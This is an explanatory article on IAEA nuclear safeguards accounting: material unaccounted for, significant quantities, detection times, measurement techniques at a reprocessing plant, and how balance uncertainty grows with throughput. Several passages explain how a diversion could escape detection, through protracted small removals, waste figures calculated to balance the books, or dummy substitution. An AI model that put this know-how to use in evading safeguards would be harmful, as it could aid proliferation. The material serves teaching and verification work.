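# Material balance accounting and material unaccounted for in nuclear safeguards

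## What inspectors must find out at a plant that handles loose nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states keep civil uranium and plutonium out of weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, every member state except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promises not to make or acquire nuclear explosives and accepts IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Each of these states keeps accounts of its material and reports them to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare the accounts with what they find in the plants.

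Inspectors' work at these plants centers on material balance accounting. The plant operator adds what came in to the starting inventory, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with a measured inventory. When uranium or plutonium is in loose form, the two figures almost never agree exactly. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF), and inspectors must judge whether it is larger than measurement error would produce.

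Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe safeguards as essentially a verification system, in which a state gives an undertaking and the IAEA checks whether it is complying. In a booklet on its methods at each type of plant, the IAEA (1985) compared its role to that of an international auditor. Its inspectors start from the working assumption that diversion (taking material out of peaceful use) is possible in any country, and look for evidence of it. The IAEA likens this to airport security, where staff screen every bag without suspecting any particular passenger. If a thorough search turns up nothing, the IAEA can conclude with high confidence that no diversion took place. A check that would have missed a diversion gives no such confidence, so the IAEA has to specify in numbers how thorough its checks must be.

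Accounting at declared plants covers only part of what safeguards must detect. In *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the US Congress after the discovery of Iraq's covert weapon programme, the Office of Technology Assessment judged that finding undeclared facilities probably mattered more than incremental improvements to safeguards at declared ones. It also judged that diversion from declared plants would become more attractive if safeguards there were allowed to decay.

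### Counted material and measured material

At most reactors, inspectors can count the fuel because it arrives as assemblies (bundles of metal-clad rods) that stay intact and identifiable while on the site. They count the assemblies, read their identifying marks, check the seals, and use radiation instruments to make sure that nobody has substituted a dummy. If the books list 157 assemblies and the inspectors find 156, either someone has made a recording mistake or an assembly is missing. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls such a site an item facility. The MUF there should be zero, and any other value indicates a problem that needs investigating.

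Bulk-handling facilities hold nuclear material as liquid, gas or powder, or as large numbers of small pieces that are not individually identified. These facilities include enrichment, reprocessing and fuel fabrication plants. An enrichment plant raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction, usually by processing uranium as a gas. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium and uranium from the radioactive waste. A fuel fabrication plant turns uranium or plutonium powder into pellets and seals them into new fuel.

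Plutonium dissolved in a tank of nitric acid cannot be counted, so its mass has to be calculated. The operator measures the volume of the liquid, draws a sample, and has a laboratory determine the plutonium concentration and the mix of isotopes. Each step adds some error to the calculated mass. More errors arise when the plutonium is removed from the tank, converted to powder, and weighed in a can.

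The difference between intact fuel and loose material matters most for small amounts. Roughly two spent fuel assemblies from a typical power reactor contain 8 kg of plutonium, about as much as the IAEA thinks a first bomb might need. While the fuel is intact, a thief would have to take two large, intensely radioactive assemblies, each numbered and listed. Once a reprocessing plant has dissolved the fuel, the same 8 kg could be removed in many small portions without making any container look empty.

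A shortfall at such a plant can also have more than one cause. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that the missing material may have left the plant or may still be inside but unmeasured. Measurement uncertainty alone may make some material appear to be missing when all of it was present and measured.

### The objective in the model agreement

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the template for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paragraph 28 defines the objective of safeguards as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence of such diversion through the risk of early detection.

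The phrase about unknown purposes means that the Agency does not have to determine what became of diverted material, as the 1985 IAEA booklet points out. This suits a method based on accounts, because a balance can show that plutonium is missing but not where it went.

Paragraph 29 makes material accountancy "a safeguards measure of fundamental importance", with containment and surveillance as "important complementary measures". Containment and surveillance use seals, cameras and similar devices to show whether anyone has moved or touched the material. Under paragraph 30, the Agency's formal technical conclusion from an inspection campaign must state the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) in each material balance area over a specific period, and the limits of accuracy of that amount. A material balance area is a defined part of a plant with recorded flows and a measurable inventory.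 A reported MUF of 2 kg would be incomplete without a figure showing whether to expect errors of 1 kg or 10 kg.

Most of the measurements behind that figure come from the party under inspection. INFCIRC/153 requires the state to run its own system of accounting and control, and the Agency verifies that system's findings, partly through independent measurements. Under the agreement, inspectors must avoid hampering the plant, may not operate it themselves, and must keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. They cannot stop a plant to measure everything whenever a doubt arises, so the Agency needs to know in advance how large a loss it is looking for and how soon it must find it. The agreement gives no figures for a "significant" quantity or "timely" detection.

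### How much material, and how soon

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for material that would be lost in conversion and manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. For timeliness, the Agency started from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon.

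The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary. The last column gives the detection times that became customary in inspection planning.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Customary detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium not yet irradiated in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxide, nitrate or other compounds | One month |
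| Unirradiated highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural, 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

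The uranium figures are for uranium-235 alone. In reactor fuel enriched to 5%, 75 kg of uranium-235 comes with about 1.4 tonnes of other uranium, and a state would have to enrich the uranium much further before using it in a weapon. That is why the quantity is larger and the time is longer.

The conversion times rest on the pessimistic assumptions that the state already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They exclude time for transport and final assembly. Even so, the detection times match the conversion times only in order of magnitude. A detection time of one month, for example, is longer than the one to three weeks needed to convert plutonium oxide. The IAEA acknowledged in 1985 that such parameters do not follow from physics alone, and that it had chosen them by technical and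 political judgement and by consensus.

Inspectors must be able to detect both abrupt and protracted diversion. In an abrupt diversion, someone removes a significant quantity at once. Customary detection times are mainly meant to catch this. In a protracted diversion, someone removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over the material balance period, which is the time between two physical inventories, typically about a year. An interim inspection might well catch an abrupt loss of 8 kg. A loss of 150 g a week reaches the same total in just over a year, but might not look unusual in any single week's accounts.

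The 2022 glossary lists the same significant quantities as the table, but its entry on detection time no longer gives fixed periods. The IAEA now defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on an acquisition path, which is a sequence of steps by which a particular state could obtain one significant quantity in metal form. For example, a state could divert spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant, and convert the recovered material into metal at a hidden site.

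This change came with the state-level approaches that the Agency began to introduce in the early 2000s. The older Safeguards Criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995, prescribed the same inspection effort for the same kind of plant and material everywhere, on the premise that any state might already have the means of conversion. A state-level approach takes account of the state's fuel cycle and technical capabilities, its cooperation with the Agency, and the quality of its own accounting system. Inspectors may have more time than the customary figure allows if the state would need many months to complete the remaining steps to a weapon, but they may need to inspect more often if it could complete them quickly. The approach can also include a performance target, such as the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. One month, three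 months and one year are therefore best read as reference values that the Agency may adjust for a particular state.

### Telling a loss from a measurement error

The statistics behind that probability are the same as those of a shop's stock-taking. Suppose a grocer sells coffee both in tins and as loose beans. If the books show 200 tins and the shelf holds 199, a tin is missing or someone has miscounted. A shortage of loose beans is harder to interpret. Over three months the shop takes in 100 sacks of about 10 kg each, weighs every sack on arrival, and sells the beans by weight. At the end, the books show that 40 kg should remain, but the bins hold 37 kg. The grocer must then work out whether somebody has taken 3 kg of coffee.

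The answer depends on the scale. Suppose that only the weighing of the arriving sacks is imperfect. If the grocer weighs the same sack several times, some readings will be a little high and others a little low. This is random error, which varies independently from one measurement to the next. If it is typically 20 g per weighing, the error in the total for 100 sacks is typically about 200 g, rather than 2 kg, because many of the highs and lows cancel. When independent errors are of equal size, the typical error of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of measurements, so 100 weighings produce 10 times the error of one.

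The scale may also be slightly out of adjustment. If it reads 20 g too high for every sack, the books overstate the coffee by 2 kg over 100 sacks. This is systematic error, which many measurements share and which does not cancel in a sum. Weighing each sack again on the same scale would not reduce it. The grocer would have to test the scale against a known weight, and even then the correction would be inexact. An error of 20 g per sack therefore makes the error in the 100-sack total ten times larger when it is systematic than when it is random.

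The standard deviation measures how widely results scatter around their average. Suppose the grocer readjusts the scale every quarter, and each readjustment leaves a new shared error with a standard deviation of 20 g per sack. Over many honest quarters, the gap between books and bins then has a standard deviation of about 2 kg, nearly all of it from readjusting the scale. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the gap stays within 2 kg in about 68% of honest quarters, within 4 kg in about 95%, and within 6 kg in 99.7%, so a shortfall of 3 kg is not unusual.

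It is not proof of honesty either. Suppose that the grocer decides to investigate whenever the shortfall exceeds 4 kg. In a quarter with no theft, measurement error alone will push the shortfall over that line about 2.3% of the time. This is the false alarm probability. The detection probability is the chance that the rule raises an alarm when a loss of a given size has really occurred, and it depends heavily on the size:

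| Coffee stolen in the quarter | Chance of an alarm with the line at 4 kg | Chance of an alarm with the line at 6 kg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 kg | 16% | 2.3% |
| 4 kg | 50% | 16% |
| 8 kg | 98% | 84% |

Raising the alarm threshold to 6 kg nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also means the grocer misses more thefts. With the same scale and records, the grocer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, while a better scale would reduce both.

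At a nuclear plant, the MUF corresponds to the grocer's gap. The standard deviation it would have from measurement error alone is the balance uncertainty, or sigma-MUF. The limits of accuracy that INFCIRC/153 requires come from the same calculation. In the IAEA glossary's example, the true value lies within two sigma-MUF of the observed MUF with about 95% confidence, and within three with 99.7% confidence.

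In 1985 the IAEA planned its accountancy checks using a detection probability of 90–95% and a false alarm probability below 5%, and it expected follow-up investigation to resolve most of the remaining false alarms. The 2022 glossary gives 1% as a typical false alarm probability. The Agency treated its detection goals as guidelines for designing inspections. If a plant's measurements could not support a goal of one significant quantity, the Agency could set a larger goal and accept a lower chance of detecting the loss of a single significant quantity.

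## Closing a material balance, step by step

A plant operator closes a balance much as the grocer does, usually once a year. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes this procedure for operators and national authorities, and the steps below mostly follow it.

The example is an imaginary reprocessing plant that takes in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the design capacity of the Rokkasho plant in Japan. About 1% of the fuel is plutonium, so 8,000 kg of plutonium, or 1,000 significant quantities, enters the process each year.

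### Drawing the balance area

The operator first proposes how to divide the plant into material balance areas, choosing boundaries that let staff measure all the flows and stocks. In *Uncertain to Unambiguous*, a paper for staff at nuclear fuel plants, Coleman (2023) likens the area to a box drawn around a problem in space and the balance period to a box drawn around it in time.

The Office of Technology Assessment described a typical reprocessing plant as having three areas. In the first, workers store the spent fuel, chop it up and dissolve it. The second holds the chemical process that separates the plutonium, and the third is the product store. The IAEA suggests a similar division for fuel fabrication plants, to keep disagreements with the shipper about incoming material out of the MUF for the process. The division also keeps large stored stocks, which staff can simply count, out of the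 process balance, so that the MUF more clearly reflects what happens in the process.

The example covers only the middle area, from the tank that collects the dissolved fuel to the cans of plutonium oxide powder sent to the store.

The operator, the state and the IAEA then agree on key measurement points, places where the material is in a form that staff can measure. Some are on the boundary, where staff measure flows, including outgoing waste. Others are tanks and storage positions inside the area, where staff measure the stock.

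### Measuring plutonium in liquid, powder and waste

Dissolved fuel collects in the input accountability tank, where the operator measures its plutonium for the first time. The mass of plutonium in a batch is the volume of the solution multiplied by its plutonium concentration.

Operators usually find the volume with dip tubes. They bubble gas slowly through a tube that ends near the bottom of the tank, and the gas pressure needed to push the bubbles out equals the pressure of the liquid above the opening. A second tube ends a known distance higher up. If P₁ and P₂ are the pressures at the lower and upper openings, d is the vertical distance between them and g is the acceleration due to gravity, then:

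density = (P₁ − P₂) / (g × d)

depth above the lower opening = P₁ / (density × g)

Staff convert the depth of the liquid to a volume using a calibration table, which they made earlier by adding known amounts of liquid to the tank. Japan's nuclear research agency describes one such system, whose pressure gauges lasted more than 15 years (JAEA, 2010). Valves reset the gauges' zero point at intervals, and staff corrected the readings for known biases.

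To measure the concentration, staff mix the tank thoroughly, draw a sample and send it to a laboratory. In the classic method, isotope dilution mass spectrometry, a chemist adds a known amount of a plutonium isotope that the sample hardly contains, such as plutonium-244, and then compares how many atoms of each isotope are present. If the chemist added 1 mg of this tracer and the mass spectrometer measures four atoms of the sample's own plutonium for every atom of tracer, the sample held about 4 mg.

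Hybrid K-edge densitometry is quicker than isotope dilution. The instrument sends X-rays through the solution at energies just below and just above the threshold where uranium begins to absorb them much more strongly. The drop in transmission gives the uranium concentration, and the X-rays that the uranium and plutonium emit give the ratio of plutonium to uranium. Cipiti, McDaniel and colleagues, in *Cost Effective Process Monitoring using UV-VIS-NIR Spectroscopy*, put the analyst's time at 20 minutes a sample, compared with four hours for isotope dilution.

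In their computer model of a plant loosely based on Rokkasho, Cipiti and colleagues assumed that operators measure one input batch every 36 hours. At that rate, the example plant would measure about 133 batches in a year of 200 working days, each containing 60 kg of plutonium. The solution at this stage might hold 2 g of plutonium per litre, so each batch would have a volume of about 30,000 litres. The year's receipts of 8,000 kg are therefore the sum of 133 results, each with its own volume and concentration.

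Some plutonium never reaches the tank because it stays in the hulls, the pieces of metal cladding left after the fuel dissolves. The manual *Methods for the accountability of reprocessing plant dissolver and waste solutions* therefore defines the plant's input as the plutonium in the tank and the hulls.

Staff can sample most tanks in the process but not the pulsed columns, where the acid solution and an organic solvent flow past each other and exchange uranium and plutonium. The composition changes along each column, so no single sample would represent its contents. While the plant is running, operators have to estimate the plutonium in the columns from a process model. Cipiti and colleagues assumed errors of 3% for such estimates.

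The plutonium solution becomes far more concentrated as it moves through the plant. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that 8 kg of plutonium takes up about 4,000 litres at the dissolver but only 30 to 40 litres after the final evaporator. A one-litre error in a volume reading therefore misstates the amount of plutonium by about a hundred times more at the end of the process than at the beginning.

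The product is the easiest material to measure well. Staff weigh each can empty and full, and a laboratory determines what fraction of the powder is plutonium. In one method, coulometry, a chemist dissolves a little of the powder and measures the electric charge needed to add one electron to each plutonium atom, or remove one from it. That charge is proportional to the number of plutonium atoms. Pure plutonium dioxide is about 88% plutonium by weight, so a can with 2.5 kg of powder holds about 2.2 kg of plutonium.

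Waste and scrap are harder to measure because a drum of contaminated gloves, filters and residues has no uniform composition, so a small sample could be badly misleading. Staff measure the radiation from the whole drum instead. Some plutonium isotopes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at almost the same moment, and a neutron coincidence counter distinguishes these bursts from the background of single neutrons. Gamma-ray measurements show the mix of isotopes, which staff need to convert the neutron count into a total mass of plutonium.

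The calibration standards and the other contents of the drum both affect the result. Hydrogen in the waste, for example, can change the neutron count. In work on plutonium-bearing sludge, JAEA (2024) and Los Alamos National Laboratory tested a more elaborate neutron counter against standards of known content and found that large amounts of iron, nickel and other impurities did not affect its results.

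### Keeping the books

The ledger for each balance area opens with the physical inventory from the end of the previous period. Staff then add each receipt and subtract each removal, so the ledger shows how much material should be present. Every entry must be traceable to the original weighing, volume reading or laboratory result. The IAEA requires operators to report plutonium in grams.

Removals include measured discards and retained waste as well as shipments. A measured discard is material that the operator has measured, or estimated from measurements, and disposed of in a form unfit for further nuclear use. Retained waste is material that the operator considers unrecoverable for the time being and keeps in storage. The operator subtracts it from the recorded inventory even though it stays in the same area and under safeguards. If the operator later returns it to the process, the IAEA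 recommends using the same factors as in the original entry, so that a change of method does not alter the recorded amount of plutonium.

### Stopping the process and taking the inventory

The physical inventory is the only part of the procedure that shows what is really there. The IAEA distinguishes three ways of preparing for it:

- In a complete clean-out, the operator stops the plant, drains the process and rinses the equipment.
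- In a partial clean-out, the operator empties only some of the equipment.
- In an in-process inventory, the plant keeps running, and staff measure or estimate the material where it is.

For the yearly inventory at a plant like Rokkasho, staff drain the material into a few well-calibrated tanks, where they can sample and analyze it accurately. Draining also removes most of the plutonium from the pulsed columns. Some material, called hold-up, always stays behind in pipes and vessels, and staff have to measure it from outside or estimate it.

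Cleaning out a whole plant is a large job. Yamamoto, Horigome and colleagues describe the flushing of Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, which is being decommissioned. Workers moved the remaining material out of the main process, then rinsed the equipment with nitric acid and purified water. Analysts measured the uranium and plutonium in the process solutions along the way. The operator completed the flushing in February 2024 to prepare for a further clean-out.

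Once material has stopped moving, inventory teams go through the area with written instructions. They group similar items, record the identity, location and contents of each one, and attach a colored label so that nobody lists it twice. The IAEA advises having different people prepare and check the lists. The operator must also allow time for laboratory analysis, because the inventory is incomplete until the last sample result is in. IAEA inspectors can begin their own verification the day after the inventory ends.

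### Calculating the MUF

The operator now has all four terms of the material balance equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of all increases, Y is the sum of all decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be present. U.S. regulations use the term "inventory difference" for the result.

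| Entry for the year | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory (PB) | 600 |
| Receipts from the input tank (X) | + 8,000 |
| Product shipped (part of Y) | − 7,920 |
| Measured waste discarded (part of Y) | − 40 |
| Book inventory | 640 |
| Ending physical inventory (PE) | − 610 |
| **MUF** | **+ 30** |

A positive MUF means that staff found less material than the books showed, as in the example, where they found 610 kg instead of 640 kg. A negative MUF means that they found more. A separation plant cannot create plutonium, so an apparent gain must come from measurement errors, mistakes in the records, or material that an earlier inventory missed. A negative MUF does not rule out theft. If errors alone would have produced a MUF of −40 kg and someone removed 10 kg, the MUF would be −30 kg.

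The missing 30 kg is nearly four significant quantities but less than 0.4% of the plutonium that passed through the plant. Measurement error could explain it if the balance uncertainty is large enough, but the four terms alone do not give that uncertainty. The IAEA treats MUF as an estimate of the amount that might have been available for diversion, not as a sign in itself that diversion has occurred.

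The operator then enters the 30 kg in the ledger as an adjustment, which lowers the book inventory to 610 kg, the opening figure for the next period. The state must send the IAEA the balance and the inventory list within 30 days of the inventory. Because the adjustment removes the missing 30 kg from the books, an inspector has to add together the MUFs from successive periods to see whether losses are building up over several years.

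### How the procedure can go wrong

The equation is only useful if staff have measured all four terms independently. Suppose the example plant did not measure its waste, and an accountant instead calculated the amount that would balance the books, 600 + 8,000 − 7,920 − 610 = 70 kg. Entering 70 kg as waste would make the MUF zero even if a thief had taken 30 kg of plutonium, because the accountant would have counted the stolen plutonium as waste.

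The same thing happens when an operator calculates the closing stock by subtracting outputs from inputs, since the stock then equals the book inventory by definition. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that one plant at La Hague in France used a running calculation of this kind and checked only that the result stayed within set limits. That plant normally had little material in process. The IAEA did not accept the method for large plants.

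Old measurements can also weaken the balance. Coleman points out that the inventory difference responds only to material that staff have measured during the period. If a can in storage appears in both inventories with the same recorded 2 kg, the two entries cancel, even if someone replaced the powder with a dummy in the meantime. Assurance about such items has to come from seals and spot checks.

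Timing errors can produce a large MUF when nothing is missing. Under the IAEA's rules, a balance period ends at midnight on the day of the inventory, and all transfers on that day belong to the period that is ending. Suppose the plant ships 25 kg that afternoon but a clerk dates the shipment the next day. The inventory team does not find the 25 kg, but the books still include it, so the MUF is 25 kg too high in this period and 25 kg too low in the next. If a batch moves from one tank to another during the inventory and the team measures it in both, PE is too large and the MUF is too low.

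Radioactive decay reduces a plutonium stock even when no one handles it. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years and decays into americium, so nearly 5% of it disappears each year. If 600 kg of plutonium containing 10% plutonium-241 sat in storage for a year, about 2.8 kg would decay. The IAEA classes this as a nuclear loss, which the operator should record as a decrease. If the operator remeasures the stock but forgets the entry, the 2.8 kg shows up as MUF.

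Disagreements between shipper and receiver are a larger problem at reprocessing plants, because nobody has measured the plutonium in spent fuel before it arrives. The reactor operator calculates the amount from the fuel's original composition and the energy the fuel produced. The reprocessing plant first enters the shipper's figure in its books. After dissolving and measuring the fuel, it records the shipper/receiver difference, which is the shipper's figure minus its own, and corrects the books.

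Suppose the reactor operators calculated that the year's fuel contained 8,120 kg of plutonium, and the example plant found 8,000 kg in the input tank and 10 kg in the hulls. The plant records the 110 kg difference in the first balance area, where it received and dissolved the fuel. Without that entry, the 110 kg would appear as MUF there. The entry corrects the books but does not explain the gap. The calculation or the measurement may have been wrong, or plutonium may have gone missing before it reached the tank. Inspectors can count and watch the assemblies until they are chopped, which helps to exclude the last possibility.

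When both parties have measured the material, they can test the difference between their figures against their combined measurement error. In a companion paper on uranium shipments, Coleman describes the usual practice of investigating any difference larger than twice the combined standard deviation. With spent fuel, one of the two figures is calculated, so they have to estimate its likely error from experience with earlier fuel.

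The cause may also be in the receiver's laboratory. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes such a case at a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany. IAEA inspectors learned that the operator was filtering the input samples before analysis, which removed fine particles of undissolved fuel. The plutonium in those particles was thought to contribute to the shipper/receiver difference. The amounts were very small but almost impossible to determine. The particles then passed into the process area and eventually into the high-level waste, where they also contributed to the MUF. If staff miss plutonium in the input but measure it in the waste, the MUF is too low, which can hide a real loss of the same size.

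## Calculating the uncertainty of the balance, and why it grows with throughput

At the last inventory, staff at the example plant found 30 kg less plutonium than the books showed. Whether that is surprising depends on the balance uncertainty, or sigma-MUF. The operator and the inspectors have to calculate this figure because they can't observe it directly, since a plant closes perhaps one balance a year and nobody knows the true amounts. They start with the error of a single measurement, work out how it builds up over a year's batches, and combine the results for receipts, shipments, waste and the two inventories.

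### The error of a single measurement

Safeguards statisticians usually write a measured amount as:

measured amount = true amount × (1 + R + S)

R is the relative random error and S is the relative systematic error. Both are small fractions that may be positive or negative. If R is +0.004 and S is −0.002, staff will record 20.04 kg for a batch that holds 20 kg of plutonium. They cannot know R or S for any particular batch, but experience with the instrument shows how large each one typically is. The standard deviations δR and δS express these typical sizes.

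R takes a new value at every measurement, while S keeps the same value until the next calibration (Shoman, 2024, *MAPIT User's Guide*). MAPIT is free software from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States for testing how well an accounting system would detect losses. Shoman chose this error model because the IAEA uses it widely. The IAEA needed a model that could combine the errors of many measurements, using error sizes estimated from inspection data.

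This model assumes that the error is proportional to the amount measured, unlike the grocer's scale, which was wrong by 20 g whatever the sack weighed. Proportional errors suit most tank and laboratory measurements, but for scales a fixed error in grams is often more realistic. The IAEA's (1982) statistical manual for safeguards gives a version of the formulas for fixed errors, in which the systematic part depends on the number of weighings instead of the number of kilograms.

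Whether an error counts as random or systematic also depends on who is using the result. Suppose a laboratory prepares a calibration standard and gets its plutonium content slightly wrong. To the laboratory, which prepares many standards, this error is random. Croft and Burr (2021) point out in *Essential Statistical Concepts* that the same error can become systematic for anyone whose measurements rely on a calibration made with that standard.

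### From one batch to a year's total

Suppose a plant measures n equal batches of m kilograms each, all under one calibration, so that the total is T = n × m. The error in the total is then:

error in T = m × (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) + T × S

The random errors are independent, so their variances add up. (A variance is the square of a standard deviation.) The sum in brackets has a variance of n × δR², and therefore a standard deviation of √n × δR. Multiplying by m, which is T/n, gives the random part of the error. The systematic part is simpler, because every batch has the same S:

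random part = T × δR / √n

systematic part = T × δS

combined standard deviation = √(random part² + systematic part²)

For 8,000 kg of plutonium measured in 400 batches, an error of 0.5% per batch makes the total uncertain by 8,000 × 0.005 / √400 = 2 kg if the error is entirely random, and by 8,000 × 0.005 = 40 kg if it is entirely systematic.

Staff measure a batch in several steps, and the IAEA's manual assigns separate errors to the weighing (or volume measurement), the sampling and the laboratory analysis because staff may repeat each a different number of times. In one of its worked examples, a plant that makes mixed plutonium and uranium fuel receives 1,536 kg of plutonium in 24 batches of 32 containers. Staff weigh every container, take four samples from each batch and analyze each sample twice. The random weighing error therefore averages out over 768 weighings, the sampling error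 over 96 samples and the analytical error over 192 analyses. The random error in the total is only 0.44 kg, nearly all of it from the analyses.

Sandia National Laboratories' web page *MUF and SigmaMUF*, on the theory behind MAPIT, gives a simpler formula. It applies both error sizes to the total for the whole period, so the variance of the receipts is T² × (δR² + δS²). This is correct if staff measure the total once. A note under the formula gives this assumption and advises users to reduce the error terms if there are more measurements. For a plant that measures hundreds of batches, the batch version above is correct for the random part.

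### Errors in the two inventories

The opening inventory adds to the MUF and the closing inventory subtracts from it. If staff measure both with the same instruments and do not recalibrate in between, S is the same in both, and its effect on the MUF is:

PB × S − PE × S = (PB − PE) × S

The systematic error therefore affects the balance only through the change in the stock. The example plant opened the year with 600 kg and closed it with 610 kg, so a systematic error of 1% has an effect of 0.1 kg. If the two inventories had independent systematic errors of the same size, the effect would be about 8.6 kg. The derivation by Sandia National Laboratories reaches the same result by adding the systematic variances of the two inventories and then subtracting 2 × PB × PE × δS² because the errors are correlated. If the operator recalibrates between the inventories, S changes and the errors no longer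 cancel.

Random errors do not cancel in this way, because staff measure the stock again for each inventory. However, if an item stays untouched and appears in both inventories with the same recorded value, its whole error cancels. Analysts following the IAEA's manual therefore remove such items from both lists before calculating the uncertainty. Croft and Burr call the remaining material, the only part subject to new measurement error, the "active inventory".

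Little of the same cancellation occurs between receipts and shipments at a reprocessing plant, because dissolved fuel and oxide powder need different measurement methods. If one instrument could measure both, the shared error would apply only to the difference between them, which is 80 kg at the example plant.

### The uncertainty of the example plant

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the plant measures its input in 400 batches of 20 kg, instead of the 133 batches of 60 kg described earlier. It measures its product in 792 lots of 10 kg, each made up of a few cans that share one set of measurements. The error sizes in the table are illustrative. Each inventory counts as a single measurement, and both are measured under the same calibration.

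| Entry for the year | Plutonium | Error per measurement (random, systematic) | Random part | Systematic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 8,000 kg in 400 batches | 0.6%, 0.5% | 2.4 kg | 40.0 kg |
| Product | 7,920 kg in 792 lots | 0.3%, 0.2% | 0.8 kg | 15.8 kg |
| Waste | 40 kg | 25% systematic | – | 10.0 kg |
| Opening inventory | 600 kg | 1%, 1% | 6.0 kg | 0.1 kg for both inventories together |
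| Closing inventory | 610 kg | 1%, 1% | 6.1 kg | (included above) |
| **Combined** | | | **8.9 kg** | **44.2 kg** |

Each combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squares in its column. The balance uncertainty is then:

sigma-MUF = √(8.9² + 44.2²) ≈ 45 kg

The MUF of 30 kg is two-thirds of the 45 kg standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed, a plant with these instruments and no losses would have a MUF of 30 kg or more, positive or negative, in about half of all years. The 30 kg is therefore not evidence of a loss. However, 45 kg is more than five significant quantities, which makes it difficult to set an alarm threshold that would detect the theft of one.

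The systematic error in the input accounts for 79% of the total variance and the random error for 0.3%, so the size of the batches hardly matters. With 133 batches of 60 kg, the random error in the input would be 4.2 kg instead of 2.4 kg, but the total uncertainty would still be 45 kg.

Applying the single-measurement formula to this plant without adjustment would give a balance uncertainty of 70 kg, because the formula would count the random error in the input as 48 kg. An overestimate like this makes a real loss harder for an inspector to detect.

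### Why the uncertainty grows with throughput

Now suppose the plant doubles its throughput by processing twice as many batches of the same size, with the same instruments and inventories.

| Errors included | 8,000 kg a year | 16,000 kg a year |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 8.9 kg | 9.3 kg |
| Random and systematic | 45 kg | 89 kg |

With random errors alone, the uncertainty would be about 9 kg in both cases. Doubling the number of batches raises the random error in the input by a factor of √2, from 2.4 to 3.4 kg, but the inventories contribute more random error than the input, and their contribution does not change. The systematic errors in the input, product and waste all double, and they dominate the total.

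The uncertainty is about 0.56% of throughput in both cases, so the larger plant measures its plutonium just as well. But a significant quantity is 8 kg however large the plant is. With the error sizes in the example, the errors in input, product and waste alone reach 8 kg at a throughput of about 1,450 kg a year, less than a fifth of the larger plant's throughput. To bring its balance uncertainty down to 8 kg, the larger plant would need to reduce it to 0.1% of throughput.

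The same difficulty arises with limits that combine a percentage with a fixed quantity. Croft and Burr cite a US Department of Energy criterion under which the inventory difference may not exceed 2% of the active inventory, up to a maximum of 2 kg. The 2 kg maximum applies once the active inventory passes 100 kg, and at 8,000 kg it would equal 0.025% of the active inventory. Croft and Burr consider even 2% extremely challenging or impractical for complex, high-throughput plants that rely on physical measurements alone.

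Large throughput is a smaller problem at plants that handle low-enriched uranium. Another worked example in the IAEA's manual is a fuel fabrication plant that takes in 240,000 kg of uranium. Its balance uncertainty is 212 kg, and systematic error accounts for 92% of the variance. If the uranium were enriched to 4%, those 212 kg would contain about 8.5 kg of uranium-235, well below the significant quantity of 75 kg. This calculation ignores errors in measuring the enrichment.

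Extending the balance over several years increases its uncertainty much as enlarging the plant does. The IAEA's manual explains that when an inspector adds up the MUFs for three years, only the first and last inventories affect the result, because each inventory in between closes one balance and opens the next, and so cancels out. The flows, though, are three times as large. For the example plant, the uncertainty of the three-year sum is about 77 kg if the calibration errors are new each year and about 133 kg if the same errors persist.

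### What reduces the uncertainty and what does not

Croft and Burr recommend drawing up an uncertainty budget, a list of how much each source of error contributes to the total. A few large sources usually dominate, and the budget shows where an improvement would help most. For the example plant, the effect of several changes, each made on its own, would be:

| Change | Balance uncertainty |
|---|---|
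| None | 45.1 kg |
| Four times as many input batches under the same calibration | 45.0 kg |
| Waste error cut from 25% to 12.5% | 44.2 kg |
| Input shared equally between two independently calibrated measurement systems | 35.1 kg |
| Input measurement recalibrated every three months | 28.8 kg |

Measuring more batches under one calibration achieves almost nothing, because it reduces only the random error in the input, which was already negligible.

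Recalibration helps because it replaces one error that lasts all year with several that can partly cancel. If the operator divides the year into k equal calibration periods, each with an independent systematic error, the systematic error for the year falls from T × δS to T × δS / √k. With four periods, the systematic error in the example plant's input falls from 40 kg to 20 kg. Using independent measurement systems has the same effect. If two systems each measure half of the input, the systematic error falls to 40 / √2, or about 28 kg.

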